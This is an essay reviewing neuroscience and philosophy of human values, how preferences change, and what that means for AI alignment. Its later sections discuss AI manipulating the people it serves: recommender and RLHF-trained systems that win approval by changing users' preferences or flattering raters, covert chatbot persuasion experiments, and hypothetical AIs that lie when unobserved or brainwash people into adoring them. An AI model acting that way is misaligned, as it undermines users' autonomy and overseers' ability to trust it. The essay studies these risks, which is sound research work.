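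People often don't need such a number to make a choice. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car can pick the orange without working out what either is worth. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents first and consider the area only if the rents are similar. People also spend a long time choosing between brands of tuna to save less money than their time is worth, which would be odd if their brains routinely put time and money on one scale.

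Recordings from neurons are ambiguous too. In a 1999 experiment with monkeys, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. The neurons may have been adjusting their sensitivity to the range of rewards on offer. Hayden and Niv think the neurons were more likely signalling which option the monkey preferred, and so reflected the result of a comparison rather than the values being compared.

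They propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value, two pictures that each stand for 0.05 ml of juice should together produce the same activity as one picture that stands for 0.10 ml. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had run this test.

Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain may instead learn directly what to do. In actor-critic, a common type of reinforcement learning, one component (the critic) estimates how good the current situation is, and another (the actor) strengthens actions that turn out better than expected. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always chooses one of the two best actions, but reading those strengths as values would wrongly suggest that the other 3-drop action is no better than the 1-drop action. Millidge thinks the basal ganglia probably use this kind of algorithm, so the account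 doesn't require a readable scale there either.

One experiment supports this idea. People learned which of two options won money more often, and separately which of two others lost money less often. They then chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, and tended to pick the losing one. This makes sense if they had learned "choose this one" and "avoid that one", but not if they had learned how much each option was worth.

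Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and argue that no universal scale exists. They imagine a university choosing between two lecturers. One scores 62 for research impact and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and the other scores 40 and 7. In their view, nothing makes 22 points of research worth more or less than 3 points of teaching, so a committee that considers only these two people has to decide which quality matters for this appointment. They admit that they can't prove that no universal scale exists, but they argue that inconsistent choices are less surprising if people have no fixed rate for trading one quality against another.

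### A weaker scale

Sripada replies that people can value options on a common scale and still choose inconsistently. Suppose employers are evenly split between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who works harder. A third candidate who closely resembles A then applies. In experiments of this kind, B's share stays at about half, while A's falls to about a quarter. In one model, employers' attention moves between personality and work ethic, and they add up each candidate's advantages on a single scale. The two similar candidates split the gains whenever attention is on personality, so the third candidate draws support from A rather than B.

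The reply to the actor-critic argument is that the brain still needs a common scale while it learns. To decide how much to strengthen an action, it has to add up rewards of different kinds, such as food and safety. Sripada makes a similar point about shortcuts like comparing rents first. People seem to learn which shortcuts are worth using, and this may require a scale for comparing accuracy with effort. But Sripada concedes that someone who uses a shortcut doesn't choose directly by value.

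This is a good defence of the claim that the brain uses a common scale somewhere, but it is less helpful to anyone who hopes to read a person's values from their brain. If the scale operates only during learning, an adult brain may retain the winning action without any record of how close the alternatives came. Sripada also describes the evidence as contested. Some neuroscientists think prediction alone can explain choice, while others, whom Sripada cites, argue that such theories still need a separate value signal.

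Experiments that interfere with the brain could provide stronger evidence than scans, but their results conflict. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites stimulation experiments showing a causal link between value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex and choices. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off the middle part of the region did not change choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need the region for simple choices between rewards they have already experienced, and that it represents the structure of a task. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that several other regions also represent value and influence choices, so these functions may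 be spread among them.

Even a perfect reading of the scale might not help an AI decide whether to buy the cigarettes. Researchers infer value from choices, and Hayden and Niv point out that this captures wanting but not liking. A smoker's craving could therefore register as a high value even if they no longer enjoyed smoking.

### Value as progress towards a goal

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) question whether things have a fixed value. A programmer gives a game-playing AI points for doing well, but there are no such points in nature. A hamburger provides a taste and some calories, and the brain has to work out how rewarding they are, which depends on whether the person is hungry, nervous or vegetarian.

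Their proposal extends an old theory of hunger and thirst. The brain represents the person's current state and a desired state, or setpoint, for each of several needs. They suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like health, money and moral worth. A reward is then a reduction in the overall distance from these goals. In a simple version,

distance = √(sum of squared shortfalls)

reward = distance before − distance after

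Suppose a student is 3 units short of sleep and 4 units short of the revision she wants to do. Her distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. One unit of revision would reduce it to 4.24, for a reward of 0.76, while one unit of sleep would earn only 0.53, so she revises. After three units of revision, another would earn 0.16, but a unit of sleep would earn 0.93.

Revision and sleep are still compared on one scale here, but the scale measures progress from the student's current position. If an AI recorded in the morning how much she valued revision, that record would be wrong by the evening. The AI would do better to learn her goals and track how close she was to each.

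Under this theory, long-term planning also becomes easier. A school student who wants a good career can't compare every possible future, but she can decide to become a lawyer and then look for steps towards that goal, such as studying for her exams.

Some evidence suggests that brains track needs and goals. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that respond to an odour associated with a particular juice, but less so once the animal has drunk its fill of it. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. In a gambling experiment, brain activity tracked people's total winnings even though the total did not affect which bet was best.

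Juechems and colleagues tested the theory more directly with a game in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Pay depended on the number of whichever animal was scarcer, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned no more than one with two of each. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice reduced the imbalance, whatever the total number of animals. This shows that the brain can represent distance from a balance between two goals, but because the game paid people to seek balance, it doesn't show that they usually do.

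Setpoints can't explain all behaviour. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that people do some things purely because they like them, such as eating more dessert when already full.

They also admit that they don't know where goals come from. The setpoints for food and water are presumably innate, but nobody is born wanting to be a lawyer. The student can't have chosen that goal for its reward either, because in this theory the reward depends on already having the goal. They suggest that some goals are steps towards simpler ones, that others come from friends or advertising, and that the choice is partly arbitrary. Millidge's account would partly explain where goals come from, because it lets the planner take them from whatever the student's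 culture has taught her to admire, so she might have wanted to be a priest if she had grown up in a different town.

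## How much of adult values comes from innate drives?

A student who became a lawyer in one town might have become a priest in another, but she may have wanted people to admire her either way. If so, her choice of career came from her culture, but she wanted to excel at it because of an innate drive, meaning a reward or reaction specified by her genes.

Nobody can put a percentage on each contribution, because she needed the drive to want to impress anyone and the town to know how. For AI, the important disagreement is over what a developer has to copy. Some researchers would give a machine something like human drives and let it learn the rest, while others would skip the drives and teach it the ideals that people have written down.

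### Seven systems shared with other mammals

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) informally divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the innate, mammalian part, they use Panksepp and Biven's list of seven emotional systems, which are seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief at separation, and play. These systems depend mainly on brain regions below the cortex. Care, for example, involves part of the hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin.

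Sarma and Hay want to use the list as a first guess for an AI that learns values by watching people. They imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, and so cooks it. A robot that expected mammals to care for one another might guess that people who stroke an animal every evening don't want to eat it. But on a farm the same animal may be both companion and food, so the robot would still have to learn about its particular family.

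They also hope that many conflicts between cultures will turn out to be shallow. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and another wants Italian food for the noodles, a Thai restaurant may suit both. But a shared drive can also cause conflict. Two parents fighting over custody are both driven to care for the same child, and understanding this doesn't settle who the child will live with.

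The paper suggests inferring goals from videos of people and of other mammals and comparing the results, but it reports no experiment. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply here too, so the inferred goals would depend on how rational the researcher assumed each species to be.

*AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) asks researchers to replicate the main findings on the neuropsychology of human values before anyone designs an AI around them. It suggests starting with research on emotions. Panksepp traced emotions to programs that evolution has conserved across species, while the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues people largely construct them through social inference. Barrett also thinks much of the research on animal emotions may rest on questionable interpretations. If that is right, Panksepp's seven systems would make a poor first guess. The evidence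 for Panksepp would be stronger if stimulating the same small brain region made people behave alike even when their cultures divide up emotions differently.

### Values that outlast their rewards

In shard theory, innate drives start the process of forming values but don't determine what a person ends up valuing. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who proposed the theory in 2022, define values as influences on decisions, or "shards", that form through past rewards and become active in particular contexts (*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, 2022).

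Suppose someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward in the joke-teller's brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or to tell the joke. After enough repetitions, the person has a shard that favours friendship whenever a friend is involved. A smoker might have one shard that becomes active after dinner and another that becomes active in the doctor's waiting room.

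This fits the finding by Skimina and colleagues that people's priorities shift with the situation, but Rigoli's model fits it too. A better test would follow people who had been praised for honesty only at work. Shard theory suggests that they would be more honest at work than at home. Millidge's account suggests a smaller difference, because the praise attaches to the concept of honesty, which is the same in both places. But under shard theory, rewarded thoughts can also generalise, so its supporters would have to say in advance how far they expect that to happen.

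The example of the smile also assumes that the brain treats a smile as a reward. A smile is physically a change in the shape of somebody's face, and shard theory doesn't explain why the brain finds that rewarding.

### How can genes refer to a friend?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has been trying to answer this question since 2019. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts with random connections and learns during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that genes specify. It contains the innate drives and sends the signals that train the Learning Subsystem, much as a reward function trains an AI.

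Some neuroscientists find this division useful. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk article whose author proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specialised training signals into the brain, calls Byrnes's work a "remarkable synthesis".

Hunger is relatively easy to explain in this way. When the body is short of food, a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus produces the feeling of hunger and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. Social drives are harder to explain. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, first published in 2022, Byrnes imagines an acquaintance called Rita whose remark about politics implies that the listener is stupid. The listener's brain represents the remark as a pattern of activity in neurons that have learned about Rita, politics and grammar. Somehow this pattern has to trigger an innate reaction.

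The genes can't wire the right neurons to the reaction, because Sam learned about Rita long after his genes were fixed. In a different life, the same neurons might have come to represent a cousin or a bus route. Sam's brain could learn the connection, but it would need a training signal that indicated when an insult had occurred, and something would have to produce that signal. Byrnes calls this the symbol-grounding problem. The brain has to connect learned concepts, which carry no labels, to reactions that existed before them.

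Goslings face a simpler version of the problem. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object, usually its mother but possibly a boot, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like and trains a second circuit to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at, until the period ends and the training stops permanently. This would let the gosling recognise its own mother although its genes contain no description of her. Byrnes offers this explanation as an exercise and says he hasn't read the research on geese closely enough to know whether it is correct.

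### Reading somebody else's feelings

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests that crude detectors in the brainstem respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a signal that means roughly "this is about a person". Other circuits, mostly in and around the amygdala, learn which thoughts tend to accompany the signal, so eventually just thinking of a person can switch it on. Byrnes explains the fear of an unseen spider in the same way. People who have learned what a spider is can feel nervous when told there is one behind them.

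The brain also needs information about what the other person feels. In Byrnes's account, this information comes from a circuit that first learns about Sam's own feelings. The circuit receives the cortex's representation of how Sam feels and learns to predict the state of his body. It might learn, for example, that the concept "stressed" goes with a racing heart. It learns only while Sam pays attention to his own body.

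Now Sam's boss, Zoe, looks up from her desk. Sam's face detector draws his attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from his own body. His concepts of feelings can then represent how Zoe seems to feel. If she looks stressed, the concept "stressed" becomes active and triggers the circuit that learned from Sam's own stress. The Steering Subsystem now has one signal for a person and another for stress, which together indicate that the person seems stressed. Neither signal requires the genes to contain a concept of Zoe.

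Learning has to pause at that moment, or the circuit would learn that Zoe is often stressed when Sam is calm and gradually stop responding to her. Byrnes distinguishes this brief response from empathy in the usual sense, which can take effort and last much longer. The response doesn't have to be kind, since a rival's distress can produce pleasure.

### Sympathy and approval

Whether Sam enjoys or dislikes Zoe's distress depends on whether his brain registers her as a friend or an enemy. How much he enjoys or dislikes it depends on how important the encounter feels. Leaving out several complications, the proposed circuit works like this:

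reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

Friendliness is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Suppose Sam likes his boss and his neighbour equally, with a friendliness of 1, but dealings with his boss feel three times as important. If the neighbour looks displeased, Sam's reward is 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1. If the boss looks equally displeased, it is 1 × 3 × (−1) = −3. If Sam came to see his boss as an enemy, with a friendliness of −1, the boss's displeasure would give him a reward of 3.

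The same circuit could also make people want approval. Sam's detectors respond especially strongly when somebody makes eye contact with him or calls out to him, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about him. He therefore gets many of his social rewards when people are pleased with him, so he learns to seek their approval as well as their happiness. Byrnes has a name for each of the four possible results.

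| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: Sam wants them to be happy | Approval Reward: Sam wants them to think well of him |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: Sam wants them to suffer | Provocation Reward: Sam wants to pick a fight |

Approval Reward can work without an audience, because a person can imagine how someone they admire would react. Byrnes thinks pride and the habit of following social norms develop this way. In a smoker, Approval Reward might first make a doctor's frown unpleasant, then the thought of the frown, and eventually the thought of being a smoker.

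Byrnes is sure of the division into two subsystems but describes the particular social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He has already revised one of them, having first thought that people wanted approval mainly from those they admired, and now thinking they want it from those whose opinions feel important. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. This example fits both views, since the boy presumably also admired his parents more than he admired the younger child.

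### How strong is the evidence?

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives several reasons to think that the desire for approval is innate. Children want admiration from a very early age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. Adults would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help them more. The desire seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies greatly between people, and some psychopaths seem to lack it. Byrnes thinks this variation is more typical of innate drives, such as sensitivity to pain, than of learned strategies, such as scratching an itch with your fingernails, which nearly everyone learns to do.

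Most of this is everyday observation, and it has other explanations. A baby depends completely on adults and could soon learn that pleasing them brings food and comfort. Learned tastes, such as a love of opera, also vary widely.

Psychopathy could provide a better test. Suppose some people don't respond to approval in early childhood but grow up hearing the same stories about honesty as everyone else. If as adults they can explain honesty but don't care about it, that would suggest that people need the drive for approval as well as culture to come to value honesty. Researchers would have to rule out other differences that might also explain the indifference, such as a weaker fear of punishment.

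Rat studies support part of the theory. Byrnes cites a 2015 study in which rats chose a path through a maze that helped another rat, and a 2014 study in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they felt friendly towards. He accepts that the rats could have done this without reading another animal's feelings. They might simply find each other's happy squeaks rewarding. Repeating the experiments with rats that couldn't hear the squeaks would test this explanation.

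Anatomy may eventually provide more direct evidence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small groups of neurons, and experiments on rodents have shown that some of these groups control innate social behaviour. This variety is consistent with genes specifying many separate reactions there. But the same regions also control breathing, body temperature and sleep, so the number of groups is weak evidence of how many are social.

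Byrnes hopes that a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons, will speed up the search. He expects a mouse connectome within years and thinks that, with funding, a human one is possible before anyone builds an AI with general human abilities. With such a map, researchers could start from the brain's face detector, list the neurons it connects to and study them one by one.

A map shows which neurons are connected but not what they do, so researchers would also have to switch some of them off. If the theory is right, a rat without the proposed circuit should still recognise its companions and avoid pain, but stop making an effort to help them. In people, the same circuit is supposed to produce both sympathy and the desire for approval, so damage to it should weaken both.

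Another prediction would be much easier to check. Byrnes suggests that extraverts and thrill-seekers, whose brains react less strongly to ordinary events, should care more about approval relative to compassion. A glimpse of a stranger in the distance wouldn't trigger their circuit, but eye contact would. He hasn't checked this prediction and doesn't consider it a strong one.

### Does status-seeking show that old drives still rule?

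Millidge accepts that people have innate drives but thinks we shouldn't look to them for the values worth giving to an AI. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) describes values as primarily linguistic concepts and argues that culture becomes the main influence once people are fed and safe.

Byrnes objected that people who are warm and well fed still want to impress their friends, and that this reward is as basic as food. Another commenter added that evolution had to make people reproduce as well as eat, so it probably gave them drives, such as status-seeking, that stay active in comfortable lives. Millidge agreed that gaining status is directly rewarding, but argued that people gain it by living up to whatever those around them admire. The same drive can therefore produce very different behaviour in a monastery and on a trading floor.

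Byrnes also objected to the emphasis on language, because people can value something they struggle to put into words, and they can value one meaning of a word without valuing another. Millidge explained that "linguistic" referred to abstract concepts in general, which language helps to shape. This makes the claim more plausible but harder to tell apart from Byrnes's view that the cortex learns the concepts.

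Byrnes and Millidge agree on more than their argument suggests. Byrnes thinks that social drives first led him to value integrity, but that he now has some motivation to act with integrity even when he knows nobody will find out. In his reply to Millidge, he traced people's wishes about what to want largely to a drive for status, but by 2026 he was arguing that status is too abstract for the genes to specify, and that status-seeking is only one result of Approval Reward. Pride is another, and it can make people defend a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them.

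Status-seeking therefore shows that an old drive is still active in adults, but not that the drive determines what they value. Researchers could test whether it does by following people who move to a community that admires different things, such as a banker who joins a monastery. If his values gradually came to match those of the monks, that would support Millidge. If some of his values never changed, and the same ones persisted in other people who moved, that would suggest that innate drives limit what culture can teach.

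In Schwartz and Cieciuch's survey, people typically put caring for those close to them first and power last, which hints at such limits. An innate drive towards sympathy could explain the first result, but so could culture, since every society needs its members to look after one another and might teach them to value doing so. The low ranking of power is weak evidence against an innate drive for status, because people may not like to admit that they want power.

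### Instincts or written ideals?

Byrnes has also considered which human drives to give an AI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) assumes that somebody has built a powerful AI that learns much as a brain does, and that its programmers can choose any reward function. Byrnes reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI should be able to as well. But he would leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, perhaps by fixing the AI's friendliness towards people above zero. If the AI recognises emotions in others by having felt them itself, though, an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in people.

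Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everybody to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that adding Approval Reward would make the AI respect people's wishes and take pride in being honest.

A desire for approval could also be dangerous in a powerful AI, which might brainwash people into adoring it. It might also behave well only while it feared getting caught, and a sufficiently intelligent AI would know when it was safe to lie. Byrnes examined his own motives to see whether honesty depends on that fear. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in being honest matters more to him than other people's reactions. One person's introspection is weak evidence about how a machine would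 develop.

Byrnes describes two ways an AI might come to take pride in honesty, using the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may have taken up wine because his friends admired connoisseurs. Or he may have loved wine first, come to admire other people who loved it, and then felt proud to be like them. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AI. Its programmers would make it dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things, and he hopes it would then admire clear and truthful explanations and take pride in giving them. An AI that started from a wish for approval might learn only to seem honest, because people reward whatever looks honest to them.

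Byrnes would ask the resulting AI to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and to explain the options to people. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but it is still his favourite because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

The AI would also have to care about the right things. In people, the detectors respond to faces and voices, and sympathy extends unevenly to animals and sometimes to objects. An AI with similar detectors might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears or, much worse, fail to treat people as deserving sympathy. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people and let people decide how the AI should treat animals.

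Millidge would rather leave human innate drives out of AI. In Millidge's view, the most dangerous human traits, such as the desire for power, come mostly from these drives, which often conflict with the ideals people write about. An AI that learned from the writing but lacked the drives could act on those ideals.

But in Millidge's own account, knowing what honesty means isn't the same as caring about it, so developers would still need some reward to make the AI pursue it. Although they could choose a better reward than evolution did, they would face much the same problem as Byrnes, because the reward would have to favour honesty over the appearance of honesty.

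The written ideals may also be flawed. The commenter who raised status-seeking pointed out that the ideas people write about most are the ones that spread best, which aren't necessarily good for people. A movement can redirect someone's compassion into recruiting more members. Another commenter wanted to avoid copying humans altogether and give a quite different kind of AI a model of how a child develops, to help it understand people. Millidge largely agreed, adding that humans themselves aren't aligned enough to copy.

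The choice depends partly on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes told Millidge that he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus if he expected language models with further training to lead to human-level AI. His 2026 proposal is for a hypothetical AI that learns like a brain, so developers who start from a language model may find it less useful.

Developers could compare the two approaches on a small scale by training copies of the same model, rewarding some for the apparent happiness and approval of the people they dealt with and others for following written principles. They could then test whether each copy lies when it would gain from lying and has good reason to think nobody would find out. The results might not hold for a much more powerful AI, but a design that failed this test would be a poor one to scale up.

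## How do preferences change, and what happens when an AI changes them?

An AI can gain people's approval by doing what they already like or by changing what they like. People's preferences also change without AI. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023), an introduction to the subject for philosophers, gives the example of a child who wants to be a firefighter but grows up to prefer tax accountancy.

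Some preferences change because people get new information. A smoker who learns that nicotine patches are cheap may start to prefer them to cigarettes, but still wants the same things from life. Other changes are fundamental, as when someone stops caring about something they used to want for its own sake. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that fundamental changes happen, although they mention the rival view that only people's information ever changes. An AI that informs a smoker about patches seems much less worrying than one that makes the smoker stop caring about health.

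### The call for a Preference Science

In 2022, Franklin and colleagues proposed a field called Preference Science, which would study cravings as well as considered goals. They argue that AI systems that change people's behaviour also change their preferences as a side effect, and they propose a causal diagram with four parts: preference, behaviour, capability (a person's skills and knowledge) and choice architecture (the setting in which people choose). Suppose a woman asks a music app for something to work to, and the app plays jazz by default. This default is part of her choice architecture, and it affects her behaviour because letting the jazz play is easier than looking for something else. Her behaviour then affects her preference, since people often come to like what they already do. Listening also teaches her to follow a solo, and this gain in capability affects her preference too,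 because people tend to prefer things they find easier. Her new liking for jazz leads her to play more of it, and the app responds by recommending more, which changes her choice architecture and starts the loop again.

The diagram helps identify routes of influence, but it doesn't show how strong they are. It can't predict whether she will end up loving jazz or getting sick of it.

She may also have views about the change itself. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as wanting to be someone who enjoys jazz. A preference-change preference is a preference about how her preferences may form. She might be delighted to learn to love jazz from a friend but object if a record label had paid the app to push it, even if she ended up with the same taste.

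According to many theories, an AI or a government should serve the preferences people would have after calm reflection with full information. Franklin and colleagues reply that wanting to be judged by one's calm self is also a meta-preference, and some people feel most themselves when they are emotional. But they don't think a weak meta-preference should automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

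### Where does influence become manipulation?

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible change and manipulation. They collect standards from other writers, which lead to different conclusions about the music app, but offer no test of their own for telling the three apart.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. By that standard, the default looks manipulative, but so does playing jazz in a café. Colburn objects to influences that leave people unable to understand why they have a preference, so he might not object to the app if it explained its defaults. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler also defend influence that helps people reach their own goals without changing those goals. By this standard, the jazz is fine if it helps the woman concentrate, but harder to defend once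 she starts to want jazz for its own sake, even though that change seems harmless.

An outside observer would also struggle to apply these standards, because they depend on what she understood and what she wanted before. They are easier to apply to extreme cases, such as subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause harm, but most recommendations are far less extreme. The draft of the EU's AI Act that Franklin and colleagues quote would have banned such techniques.

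### When an AI can change its own judge

Most alignment methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models a person as having a different reward function for each state of mind. An AI's action can then change the person's state of mind, and with it how they judge that action. "Satisfy the user's preferences" no longer describes a single goal, because it doesn't specify which state of mind counts.

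In their main example, an AI decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a believer the next day; otherwise he is his usual self. His usual self rates a day with conspiracy theories −100 and a day without them 10. As a believer, he rates a day with them 100 and a day without them −100. The table shows the totals over two days if Bob starts as his usual self.

| Who judges | No conspiracy theories | Conspiracy theories on both days |
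|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 − 100 = −200 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 − 100 = −200 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Bob as he is on each day | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 + 10 = 20 | 100 + 100 = 200 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing the judge, and find a fault in each.

One option is to score each day by the preferences Bob has on that day, which is roughly what recommender systems that maximise clicks do. Under this rule, an AI planning over two days leaves him alone, but an AI planning over three days converts him, because that scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. The researchers prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after changing. If the changed person is easier to please on average, an AI that plans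 far enough ahead will always score highest by changing them.

Judging everything by Bob's final preferences is worse, because the AI then converts him even if it plans only one day ahead. The researchers think standard RLHF resembles this rule. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can raise its score by winning them over with flattery or a confident tone.

An AI that goes by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he isn't already a believer. If he is, the AI keeps him a believer and pulls him back if he drifts away. This rule can also make people miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then hates it.

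The AI could instead use the preferences Bob would have had if it had done nothing. This allows for natural change, but the AI can't help Bob improve on that change, and the AI would still turn Derek into a poet. A stricter version lets people judge each day by the preferences they have at the time, but forbids the AI from altering how those preferences would naturally develop. In most of the researchers' examples, the AI then does nothing.

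An AI that considers only the next moment can't plan to change anyone's preferences. But it will keep serving clickbait, because each headline appeals to the user immediately and the disillusionment comes later. Designers could instead treat one state of mind as the correct one, which works if they choose well, but the rule gives them no way to choose.

The researchers themselves propose that an AI should act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, so that no version of the person is worse off by their own standards. But Bob's two selves disagree so completely that the AI can never act.

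### Whose preferences count?

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is on the sofa, tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her, but if it did, she would feel energetic and want more nudges. The researchers give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only these numbers can do both.

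So the AI needs information that isn't in the numbers. Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she wanted someone to push her, whereas Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. A wish about how one's own preferences change is a preference-change preference, and the researchers accept that their model can't represent one directly.

Bob's new preference also depends on false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an AI could judge outcomes by what a person would want if their beliefs were correct, which would give little weight to Bob's approval while he holds those beliefs. This test wouldn't settle Diana's case, because she knows the same facts whether she is tired or energetic. Current methods for learning rewards also mix up beliefs, moods and preferences, so an AI may not be able to tell which has changed.

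The philosophical question is older than AI. Strohmaier and Messerli ask how a student can rationally choose a course of study that may change which career they want. The earlier self has to make a decision that the later self will live with. Derek's case counts against always obeying the earlier self, and Bob's against always trusting the later one. It seems more sensible to give the later self's approval more weight when the person learned something true or asked for the change, and less when the AI gains from the change.

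Sometimes a person has no earlier preference for an AI to override. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that someone choosing from a film-streaming service probably hasn't ranked everything on it, and that gaining a new preference is also a kind of preference change. Many of the opinions that people make up when asked may be new preferences of this kind. An AI that supplies a missing opinion may have more influence than one that argues against a firm view, even though it isn't defying anyone's wishes.

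### Can chatbots change political attitudes?

When Franklin and colleagues wrote about AI changing preferences in 2022, they could point mainly to recommender systems. They cited an argument by Evans and Kasirzadeh that these systems could create a runaway loop between behaviour and preference. Researchers have since run large experiments with chatbots.

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The strongest models shifted these ratings by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking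 to GPT-4o remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point. They also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

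This suggests that many people changed their beliefs about the world, sometimes to false ones, and supported different policies as a result. Someone who comes to think a tax cut will create jobs may support it without caring more about jobs. The experiment didn't test whether people's deeper preferences changed.

A paid survey also guarantees that the conversation takes place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use, where a suitable moment may not arise. They gave a chatbot to 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue covertly against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups kept an ordinary chatbot for the next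 eight weeks, after which one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the first measure and indistinguishable from zero on the second. One reason is that there were few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers chose the topic because it relates to everyday worries about work and money, and they added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

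The real gap is probably less than tenfold, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight away. If that effect faded as much in a month as the effect in the British study did, about 0.14 would remain, still four times the covert effect. In a separate test on the same platform, people paid to discuss social media with a favourable chatbot moved 0.17 standard deviations towards its view, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

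People in the covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might therefore lose customers. But Velez and colleagues tested only one issue and changed only the chatbot's instructions, so a company that trained a model to persuade might do better.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. There is less evidence about AI's effect on moral views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgments that lasted about two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up.

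### Can chatbots change what people want?

People's choice of whom to confide in is closer to a preference than their opinion of a policy is. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

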